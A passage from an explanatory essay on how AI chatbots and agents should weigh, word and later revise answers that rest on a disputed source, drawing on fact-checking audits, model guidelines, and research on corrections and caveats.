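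Expressions of concern are harder to study than retractions because they provide no final verdict against which to grade an AI's answer. Thelwall's 2026 test drew on an earlier collection of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles but used only retracted ones. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios contain no journal notices. These studies therefore support only an educated guess about how a web-connected assistant would treat the notice on the supplement trial. It would probably understand the notice if it opened the page, but the effect on its answer might vary as widely as the swap effects do.

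Researchers disagree about what most limits models' ability to judge claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. With the summaries, the best setup scored 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale that averages performance across the possible verdicts, compared with 0.27 without them. The researchers concluded that poor access to the right information limits models more than poor reasoning does.

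That is a fair conclusion for claims that somebody has already checked. A PolitiFact summary is likely to contain the verdict or something close to it, so the model mainly has to read the summary. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the models had all the relevant information but no verdict, and several made almost no use of that information. For the disputed trial, a model needs to find the notice, but there is no verdict for it to copy.

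### Claims that are still spreading

News stories test the same abilities under more time pressure. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about viral claims just before it published its own articles, and again afterwards. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Many of the early errors involved pictures. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission, as real. After Full Fact's fact-check went online, Grok and one Gemini model used it to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models did not change their answers. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected its answer.

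Access to a correction evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which had earlier attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

AI systems have also been too sceptical. Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the claim after publication. The footage had a false caption, so the right response was to reject only the caption.

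Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from its articles without a comparison group of claims that nobody fact-checked, though some answers cited the articles. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the test used a developer interface and gave the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. These objections limit what the test shows about ordinary users' experience, but they matter less when comparing a model's answers before and after a correction.

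#### Declining less and answering more

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a repetition of the falsehood or a non-response. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two audits of ten leading chatbots.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
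|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda and content farms. The headline figure is the rise in falsehoods, but debunks rose too. Chatbots used to decline 31 of every 100 questions, and the totals suggest that they now answer about 14 of those correctly and 17 incorrectly.

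Whether users are better off with the 2025 chatbots than the 2024 ones depends on c, the penalty for a non-answer in Chow's rule. Chatbots lost 18 + 31c points per hundred questions in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The 2024 chatbots, which declined to answer more often, are better for users if c is below about 0.55. For medical questions, c could well be lower than that if the chatbot refers the user to a pharmacist.

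The figures vary between editions. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, a month before the 35% result. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in the January audit. That audit used only ten claims, so a single hoax that fooled every chatbot would add ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026 with the same number of chatbots and claims, but provides the results only to people who request the full report.

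Timing also affects the results. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and models begin to cite debunks as they appear. A low score may therefore mean that a chatbot handled the available evidence badly, or that there was little good evidence yet.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gave chatbots an easier task in this respect, because some of its claims had been circulating for months. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

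Chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Chatbots do repeat some propaganda, but that isn't a good reason to send users back to an ordinary search engine.

These audits test chatbots on claims known to be false. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a chatbot as failing to respond if it says it lacks the context to judge, and as spreading misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a caveat. Those rules seem right for fabricated stories, but for the supplement trial, saying there isn't enough information to judge may be correct, and reporting the finding with a caveat may be what the user needs. Training a chatbot to do well on these audits could make it too quick to debunk claims that are still unresolved.

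### Telling the user about the dispute

A chatbot can find a problem with a claim but not mention it until late in its answer. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Meta AI said that it could find no confirmation from either government, but it first said so in the sixth paragraph, under a heading about context and caveats, and repeated it at the end.

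NPR did not count such answers as debunks. A debunk had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Google complained that many of the answers marked as failures provided useful context and links. That objection has some merit for careful readers, but many people stop after the first paragraph, and Meta AI's first paragraph presented an invented report as real.

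ChatGPT did better with a question about how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president. It explained that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. That answer gives readers reason to doubt the figure without claiming to know the true one, as a good answer about the supplement trial would.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of openness automatically. The method splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every document the model received. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. An answer with two conflicted claims out of four scores 0.5, and lower scores are better. "The supplement lowers blood pressure" would be conflicted if one trial found a benefit and another found none. "Some trials found a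 benefit, but others did not" would not be, because the method accepts partial support and each trial supports part of the sentence.

In one study, Qwen3-32B and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 each wrote 100 short reports on contentious topics, using documents that disagreed. When the models were simply told to write a report, between 51% and 54% of the claims were conflicted.

Asking the models for balance barely helped. A brief instruction to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score from 0.513 to 0.504, and detailed rules lowered it to 0.502. For Qwen3-32B, the brief instruction lowered the score from 0.539 to 0.520, but the detailed rules raised it to 0.558.

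The small effect of the prompts may be partly due to the method. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed rules lead a model to write "A reports a benefit" and "B reports no benefit" as separate claims. Each claim then counts as taking one side, although a person who read both would think the report balanced. The small effect is therefore weaker evidence of persistent overconfidence than it first appears.

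ConflictScore's more serious gap for disputed sources is that it treats every document as equally trustworthy and looks only for documents that contradict a claim. The journal's notice casts doubt on the trial without contradicting its result, so the method could label the notice irrelevant and give a full score to an answer that never mentioned it.

Feeding detected conflicts back to the model improved answers on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only told it to pay attention to the evidence. Where the method had detected a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed five of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

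In one example from the study, a model correctly answered a question about chewing gum in Singapore, where importing and selling gum is illegal but chewing it is not. It then switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted the right one. Telling a model about a conflict prompts it to reconsider, but it may then simply adopt the majority position.

Models also leave out qualifications when the sources don't disagree. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which leading chatbots were asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and attributed claims to sources inconsistently. *Dead Science Walking* cites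 research in which AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the findings in 26% to 73% of cases. An agent could easily drop a warning about the supplement trial in the same way when it condenses its notes into one line of a guidance sheet.

A citation may not support the sentence it follows. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. So a user still needs to open the notice to check whether the journal has questioned the trial.

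### Working out which step failed

It is seldom possible to tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. Claude may have given propaganda too much weight, or its search may have returned little else. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which would also produce the pattern NPR found.

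A developer can tell the possible explanations apart for the clinic's agent by changing one thing at a time. If the agent recommends the supplement without mentioning the notice, the developer first checks its search records to see whether it opened the notice. If it didn't, the developer pastes the notice into the input and runs the task again. A suitably cautious answer would mean that the agent can handle the dispute when it has the notice, so its search needs improving.

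If the recommendation stays the same, the developer can ask the agent in a separate session whether the trial is disputed, and how likely the supplement is to work, both when the agent sees the notice and when it doesn't. An agent that recognises the dispute but gives 0.66 both times has the same problem as Qwen3.8-27B. A weighting rule in the prompt might help, but better search would not. If the agent's estimate falls to about 0.50 with the notice but the guidance sheet doesn't change, the agent has weighed the notice without reflecting it in the sheet, so the developer needs to change how the agent writes the sheet. Each comparison needs several runs with the documents in different orders, because some models give a different answer when only the order changes.

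## How should an answer that relies on a disputed source be worded?

An agent can weigh the journal's notice correctly and still write a guidance sheet that never mentions it. AI developers' published guidelines for how their models should behave contain plenty of advice on uncertainty, honesty and balance, but little that applies directly to a disputed source.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

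Honesty and transparency is one of the new Spec's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). A user who clearly hopes the supplement works should therefore hear about the journal's notice just as a sceptic would.

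Neither article mentions a rule for sources under investigation, but an earlier update comes closer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks how much of the supplement to take to lower blood pressure is relying on the premise that it works, which is in doubt but has not been shown to be false.

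In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. Answering from a trial that may or may not be sound is one of those cases.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains more detailed advice on wording. Its rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less certain or when a mistake could cause more harm. By default, it should use ordinary language, such as "I think" or "If my sources are correct", and avoid percentages unless asked for them.

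The same text ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. With the supplement at a probability of 0.50, the chatbot can't tell whether a hedged "yes" would be the second-best outcome or the second-worst. But it can say confidently that the journal has questioned the trial, because that will remain true whatever the inquiry finds.

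OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also includes an example that comes close to flagging a dispute well. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the recommended answer gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the reasons as fact and one that dismisses the matter as speculation. However, the reports in this example are unverified, and nobody has challenged them. The Spec lists five causes of uncertainty, including outdated information and the limits of the model's knowledge, but not an open challenge to a source.

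How easily a warning can be dropped depends on whether it counts as an expression of uncertainty or as part of being honest. In the 2025 text, the advice on uncertainty is a guideline that context alone can override. Only a user or developer can override the rule against lying, and they must do so explicitly. That rule covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If a clinic asks for short answers, a model might reasonably drop a few phrases like "I think", but it shouldn't drop the journal's notice.

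Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rejects help that is watered down and hedges everything, and says that being unhelpful is never trivially safe. But it also generally ranks being ethical, which includes honesty, above being helpful. Neither principle specifies how much to say about a disputed trial.

Anthropic's instructions for its chatbot, Claude, are more specific. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, asks for brief caveats, with most of the response devoted to the main answer. When Claude states a specific figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say so at that point. It may also refuse to give a one-word answer on a contested issue. The prompt has no instruction about disputed sources, and the rule on verification doesn't quite cover them, because Claude could verify that the trial reported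 a fall in blood pressure, quote the figure correctly and still leave out the notice.

### What a useful flag contains

When an AI system relies on a disputed source, it should tell the user who disputes what, on what grounds, what stage the dispute has reached, and how the answer would change if the challenge succeeded.

| Part of the flag | In the supplement example | What the user may get wrong without it |
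|---|---|---|
| Who disputes what | The trial's own journal has questioned its data | Thinking that a rival company complained, or that a new trial found no benefit |
| Grounds | Published figures don't match a recalculation | Assuming fraud, or assuming a technicality |
| Stage | The journal is still investigating | Believing that the journal has already retracted the trial |
| Effect on the answer | Without this trial, there is little reason to expect a benefit | Concluding that the supplement has been shown not to work |

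In the earlier calculations, belief in the supplement after a dispute ranged from 0.66 to about 0.35, depending on who had complained and how well founded the complaint was. If a chatbot says only that the trial is disputed, the user can't tell which of these cases applies.

The chatbot should take the grounds for the dispute from the notice, not from memory, because when Thelwall's offline models recognised a retraction, they usually explained it wrongly. The chatbot's wording shouldn't be stronger than the journal's. If the journal has said only that it has concerns about the data, a chatbot that says the data may be fake, without support, is making a new accusation. If the notice gives no grounds, the chatbot should tell the user that.

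Explaining how the answer would change is the hardest part because the chatbot has to identify the other evidence for its conclusion. If two sound trials also found a benefit, the flag should instead end, "Even without this trial, the other two suggest that it works." A model that learned the claim in training may be unable to identify that evidence, but it can still search for other trials and report what it finds.

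A qualifier is much better placed near the relevant part of an answer than at the end if the main conclusion depends on the disputed source. OpenAI's 2025 text allows either position. Meta AI's caveat about the French magazine story came too late for many readers.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts in NATO countries record doubts about a source using versions of the Admiralty code. They give each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

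| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades roughly match the distinction between undercutting and rebutting. The journal's notice is a reason to change the supplement trial's letter grade, perhaps from B to F, while a larger trial that found no effect is a reason to change its number grade. Unlike Wikipedia's "no consensus" rating, the code also separates a mediocre source (C) from one that nobody can assess (F).

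However, F normally means that an analyst has no basis for judging the source. It would therefore cover both a new website and a trial that is under inquiry and has detailed evidence against it. An AI system that stored only "F3" would not record whether the source was unverified or disputed.

People also have trouble keeping the two grades apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, studied ratings of US Army reports and found that most paired equivalent grades, such as B with 2. Some of this is expected, because reliable sources tend to supply credible information, but if the number nearly always follows from the letter, it adds little.

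Readers also interpret the grades inconsistently. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw combinations of grades and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. They treated "cannot be judged" as worse than the three favourable grades and better than the two unfavourable ones. When the letter and number conflicted, analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent in their own repeated judgements.

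These experiments were small, but they weigh against showing users a code, because trained analysts were least consistent when the grades were mixed. A disputed trial often has mixed grades, for instance when a doubtful source makes a plausible claim. The clinic's agent could reasonably keep separate grades in its own records, but patients need the reasons in words.

### How people respond to a chatbot's uncertainty

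In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and had less confidence in the engine. They also answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

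One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" makes clear whose answer is in doubt, while "it's not clear" could be a remark about medicine in general. If so, naming the journal and the trial might work better still, but Kim and colleagues didn't test a warning that attributed the doubt to a third party. Their result also comes from questions with known answers. Relying less on an answer helps when it is wrong, but while a dispute is open, nobody can tell whether the user decided correctly.

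Confident wording also carries risk. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on language models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Current models are far more accurate than those, but the finding about people is less likely to be out of date. Users probably treat a plain statement about the supplement as a confident one, so a chatbot can't signal doubt just by leaving out words like "certainly".

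Matching the wording to the model's confidence seems to help. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's default explanations. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

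Research on other kinds of communication suggests that admitting doubt reduces trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Telling people that a figure was uncertain slightly reduced their trust in it and in its source, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

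That conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's 2025 preference for conversational language over percentages. A range isn't always available, though, and "between 35% and 63%" would sound as if somebody had measured the supplement's chances, when those figures depend on a made-up prior. For a disputed trial, it is probably better to describe the dispute precisely. If a user asks for a number, the chatbot can give a rough range and explain where it came from.

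### Weak challenges and empty caveats

A chatbot that always mentions disputes can make a weak one seem more serious than it is. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an economic question. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split, even though they could also see the totals.

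So an answer that gives an accurate count can still mislead if it gives each side equal space. Suppose a rival company has filed a complaint against the supplement trial, as it does against many others regardless of their quality. A reply such as "Some researchers say it works, while others dispute the findings" would present a complaint that carries almost no information as an equal side in a scientific debate. The chatbot should leave the complaint out unless the user has heard about it, in which case it can briefly explain why the complaint counts for little.

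OpenAI's 2025 text has a sensible rule that a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and should avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" where no valid opposing view exists. In disputes about sources, though, evidence should count for more than acceptance, because a well-supported view may not be widely accepted. A chatbot that went by acceptance would play down Bolland and colleagues' findings, which the journals did not address.

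The opposite error is to attach a caveat to every answer, which doesn't help users tell which answers are affected. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers rest on a disputed source. If all 1,000 end with "some of this evidence may be unreliable", an answer with the caveat still has only a 20% chance of resting on a disputed source. If the chatbot instead adds the same caveat to 180 of the 200 affected answers and mistakenly to 40 of the others, about 82% of answers with the caveat rest on a disputed source, compared with under 3% of those without it.

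Blanket caveats can also make users doubt sound sources, just as the general advice in Clayton and colleagues' study made people doubt true headlines. Users who see the same disclaimer in every answer may learn to skip it, even when it matters.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The change helps if the model drops only those caveats, but the announcement gives no figures on whether useful ones disappeared too. Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose preferences developers use to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on those preferences might drop the warning about the supplement trial along with the unnecessary caveats.

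A caveat is generic if it could appear unchanged under an answer about a different supplement. "Evidence can change, so consult a professional" is generic by this test, while "The journal is checking this trial's figures" is specific to the answer it accompanies.

### Stating which sources the chatbot checked

When a chatbot flags one paper out of ten, readers may trust the other nine more, which is called the implied truth effect. To avoid this, the chatbot can say what it checked, as in "I searched for journal notices on all ten papers today and found one." If it could check only six, it should say which four it didn't check. "I found no notices" is safer than "the other papers are reliable", and a date is useful in anything people will keep, such as the clinic's sheet.

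The obvious drawback is length. A 15-word line adds little to a long answer, but separate status reports on ten papers could easily be longer than the advice. Anthropic's request for brief caveats would rightly discourage that. Length can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate. A long list of checks might therefore persuade people that the supplement works, when it shows only that the chatbot was thorough.

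Under the advice on side effects in OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should summarise the key points first when the details are extensive, and provide a fuller record if the user asks. Source checks can be handled the same way, with a one-sentence summary in the answer and the individual results available through a link or a follow-up question. But the answer itself should state the disputed paper's status.

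### Three replies about the supplement

Suppose the user with mildly raised blood pressure asks whether to take the supplement. The chatbot has found the trial and the notice but no other trials.

A reply that gives the trial less weight without saying so might read: "It might lower your blood pressure, but I wouldn't count on it. I'd keep taking any medicine you've been prescribed."

An AI system that declines to answer might say, "I can't tell you whether this supplement lowers blood pressure. A pharmacist can check whether it's safe with your other medicines."

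A reply that flags the dispute might read: "I wouldn't rely on this supplement for now. The only trial I found reported a benefit, but the journal that published it has since warned that some of the figures don't match a recalculation, and it is still investigating. If the trial turns out to be unreliable, there's little reason to expect the supplement to help. I'd keep taking any prescribed medicine and ask a pharmacist before adding this."

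| | Downweighted without comment | Declined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user learn what the chatbot thinks? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the user learn why the evidence is weak? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the user check the reason? | No | No | Yes, by reading the notice |
| Does the user know what news to look for? | No | No | Yes, the journal's decision |
| What can the user do next? | Follow the advice or ignore it | Ask a pharmacist | Decide, ask a pharmacist, or wait for the journal |

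The first reply is short and gives sound advice. But if the user later finds the trial elsewhere, perhaps on the seller's website, they will see a published study with a positive result and may conclude that the chatbot missed it. A user who received the flagged reply would already know about the study and what is wrong with it. The first reply also omits information that would materially change the user's understanding, which OpenAI's 2025 text treats as a kind of lying when it is deliberate.

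Declining to answer protects the user from a wrong answer about the supplement, and the case for declining gets stronger as mistakes become more harmful. In this example, declining also withholds the notice, which the chatbot knows about and which isn't in doubt. Caution about whether the supplement works is a poor reason to leave out the dispute, because the chatbot can report the dispute without making a prediction.

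The flagged reply is several times as long as either of the others, and some users will read only its first sentence, so that sentence has to give the advice, as "I wouldn't rely on it for now" does. The extra length is worthwhile here because the answer depends on one trial. If a dozen sound trials had settled whether the supplement works, the notice wouldn't change the advice, and the chatbot could leave it out or mention it in a clause.

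The clinic's guidance sheet has less room than a chat, so the agent could write a short entry such as "Not recommended at present: the journal is investigating the data in the main trial (checked 5 December 2026)", with a link to the journal's notice. A nurse can act on that entry without opening the link, and a doctor whose patient insists that the supplement works can read the notice itself.

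## What should change once the dispute is settled?

The sheet's entry, "Not recommended at present", will be out of date as soon as the journal reaches a decision. The agent should then lower its probability that the supplement works from 0.50 to 0.30 if the trial proves unreliable, or raise it to 0.79 if the trial proves reliable. It can't know in advance which, so it needs records that let it make either change.

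### What the system needs to have stored

Once the dispute is settled, an AI system should recalculate its belief from the full list of reports, so that it includes any evidence that arrived during the inquiry. Suppose an unconnected team also reported a benefit in that time, in a trial with a 0.5 chance of being reliable. Belief should then be 0.90 if the first trial proves reliable and 0.50 if it doesn't. If the journal clears the first trial and the system just restores its belief from before the notice, 0.66, it ignores the second trial.

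Revising conclusions after the dispute is settled requires a record of how much weight each source had, why, and which conclusions used it. Overwriting old values loses that record. *MoM* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, points out that a mistaken update cannot be undone if the memory has overwritten the old value. Its system keeps each displaced value, along with where it came from and what it replaced. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends also storing unresolved checks, such as "journal's decision pending", so that later revisions must address them.

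The agent should keep these records after the verdict too, because verdicts can change, as when a Community Note loses its Helpful status.

The agent also needs to know what it told whom, because correcting its own files doesn't correct the printed sheet a patient already has. A distribution list is enough for the clinic's sheet. A chatbot's list of everyone who asked about blood pressure would be sensitive health information, so it seems better to keep the claim in each user's own history and correct it when they return.

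### If the journal retracts the trial

People often keep using information even when they know its source has withdrawn it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes and repeats the classic demonstration, a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert.

American students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started in a closet. One group first read that the closet had contained carelessly stored flammable materials, and later that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire. The difference was large, about 1.5 standard deviations. Laurent and colleagues found the effect again in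 a small sample of 44 French speakers.

An earlier replication by Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between the groups, but the control group's message also mentioned the paint and gas cylinders that the closet did not contain. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the mention alone might have suggested the idea. If so, a correction could do some harm to people who never saw the original claim, so there is reason to send it only to those who did.

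Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction vary a lot. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 876 people began with an average opinion of 4.08, close to neutral. Misinformation raised the average to 4.82, and a retraction lowered it only to 4.62, about a quarter of the way back. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* and found a much smaller average influence after correction, a correlation of 0.05.

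Researchers also disagree about whether corrections work for scientific claims. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies found that corrections had no statistically significant effect on average. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion.

Retractions fall short even when people have no prior opinion to defend. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026), in *Retractions*, tested this with a neutral task about balls drawn from urns. Participants changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after new evidence that should have had the same effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning versus Unlearning*, estimates the shortfall at about a third. Participants also took longer over retractions and made more mistakes, which suggests that they find retractions harder to reason about.

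The clinic can make its staff's reasoning easier by telling them "We no longer have good evidence that this supplement lowers blood pressure" instead of only "the trial has been retracted." It should also explain what went wrong with the trial if the journal has said. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* found that a detailed warning about misinformation's continued influence worked better when people also received a plausible alternative explanation, though even the combination did not eliminate that influence. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, so the clinic should send this correction itself.

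### Flagging early or correcting later

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,683 people on whether it is best to warn people before they see a claim. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

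| When the tag appeared | Change in misjudged headlines a week later |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a verdict given after someone has guessed whether a headline is true works as feedback, which people remember well. A reader told beforehand that the headline is false may pay it little attention and forget the label.

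This is a weak reason to keep quiet about the journal's notice. The tags in the experiment were final verdicts shown immediately after each headline, whereas the journal may take years to reach one. A user who hears nothing in the meantime could buy the supplement and stop taking a prescribed drug.

There is also evidence that doubts about a source need to come early. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 435 people read a report where one reporter blamed a company for killing fish and another withdrew the accusation. Some participants learned before each statement whether the reporter was a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger, while others learned this only after reading the statement and answering questions about it. In a test 45 minutes later, participants relied less on the accusation if its source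 was unreliable, but only if they had known this before reading it.

Participants who did not yet know who the first reporter was took the accusation about as seriously as those who knew the reporter was credible. A chatbot that leaves out the notice may therefore be giving the trial full credibility.

These two findings are compatible because they concern different messages. The chatbot should give the journal's notice before the trial's result or in the same sentence, because the notice is information about a source. A separate follow-up message is probably the most memorable way to deliver the journal's decision, which is a verdict. Nobody in either experiment waited months between the two messages, so we don't know how well this works over the length of a real inquiry.

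### If the journal clears the trial

A mistaken warning can lead people to discard accurate information, an effect called tainted truth. In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 American adults watched a four-minute video of three speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Depending on the group, the article was vague, accurate, or wrong about 11 of 20 facts. Some participants in each group then read a warning that parts of the article were inaccurate. Everyone then took a test on the 20 facts as presented in the video.

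People who read the accurate article without a warning got roughly three quarters of the answers right. The mistaken warning lowered scores by 8.4 percentage points on nine of the facts and by 4.9 points on the other eleven, though only the first drop was statistically significant. Readers who got the warning also chose "none of the answers are correct" about 15% of the time, compared with 7% without it.

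After a justified warning, people repeated the misleading article's errors 25% of the time instead of 33%. The harm from the mistaken warning was therefore about as large as the benefit from the justified one. People who received the mistaken warning still scored higher than the 59% scored by those who had read the vague article, so they kept some of the benefit of the accurate one. However, the experiment tested memory of a video, which is different from belief in a medical finding.

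That experiment doesn't show whether withdrawing the warning would restore belief, because nobody withdrew it. The indirect evidence is mixed. If withdrawing a warning falls one-third short, as the retractions did in the urn task, a reader who should move from 0.50 to 0.79 would stop at about 0.69. But the effect of accusations against people may fade more completely once they are withdrawn. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed evidence on whether withdrawn claims continue to affect impressions of a person, and an earlier set of four experiments found no such effect.

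Now that the journal has cleared the trial, the clinic should say so at least as prominently as it announced the notice, and say what the journal checked. It should remove the warning from the sheet and not replace it with a label such as "formerly disputed", which would prolong the doubt for no benefit. The agent should still keep the history of the dispute in its own records.

### How software can track what rested on the trial

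Software can recalculate its conclusions exactly, rather than updating by a third too little, as long as it can identify which ones need to change. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief if those reasons fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the same idea to the memories of language-model agents.

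For the supplement, the system might start with the premises that the trial reported a benefit and that its data are sound. They support the conclusion that the supplement probably works, which supports a recommendation on the sheet. If the journal retracts the trial because its data are unreliable, the second premise fails. The system then marks the conclusion and the recommendation "out" without deleting them, unless a second trial independently supports the conclusion. If the journal later reverses its decision, the system marks them "in" again, and no one has to rewrite them.

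Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. This suits an open dispute because the agent can look up what it would believe under either outcome before the journal decides. Neither version naturally represents a probability of 0.50, since beliefs are either supported or not. An agent could sensibly combine the two methods, using the recorded links to find which beliefs need updating and Bayes' rule to work out by how much.

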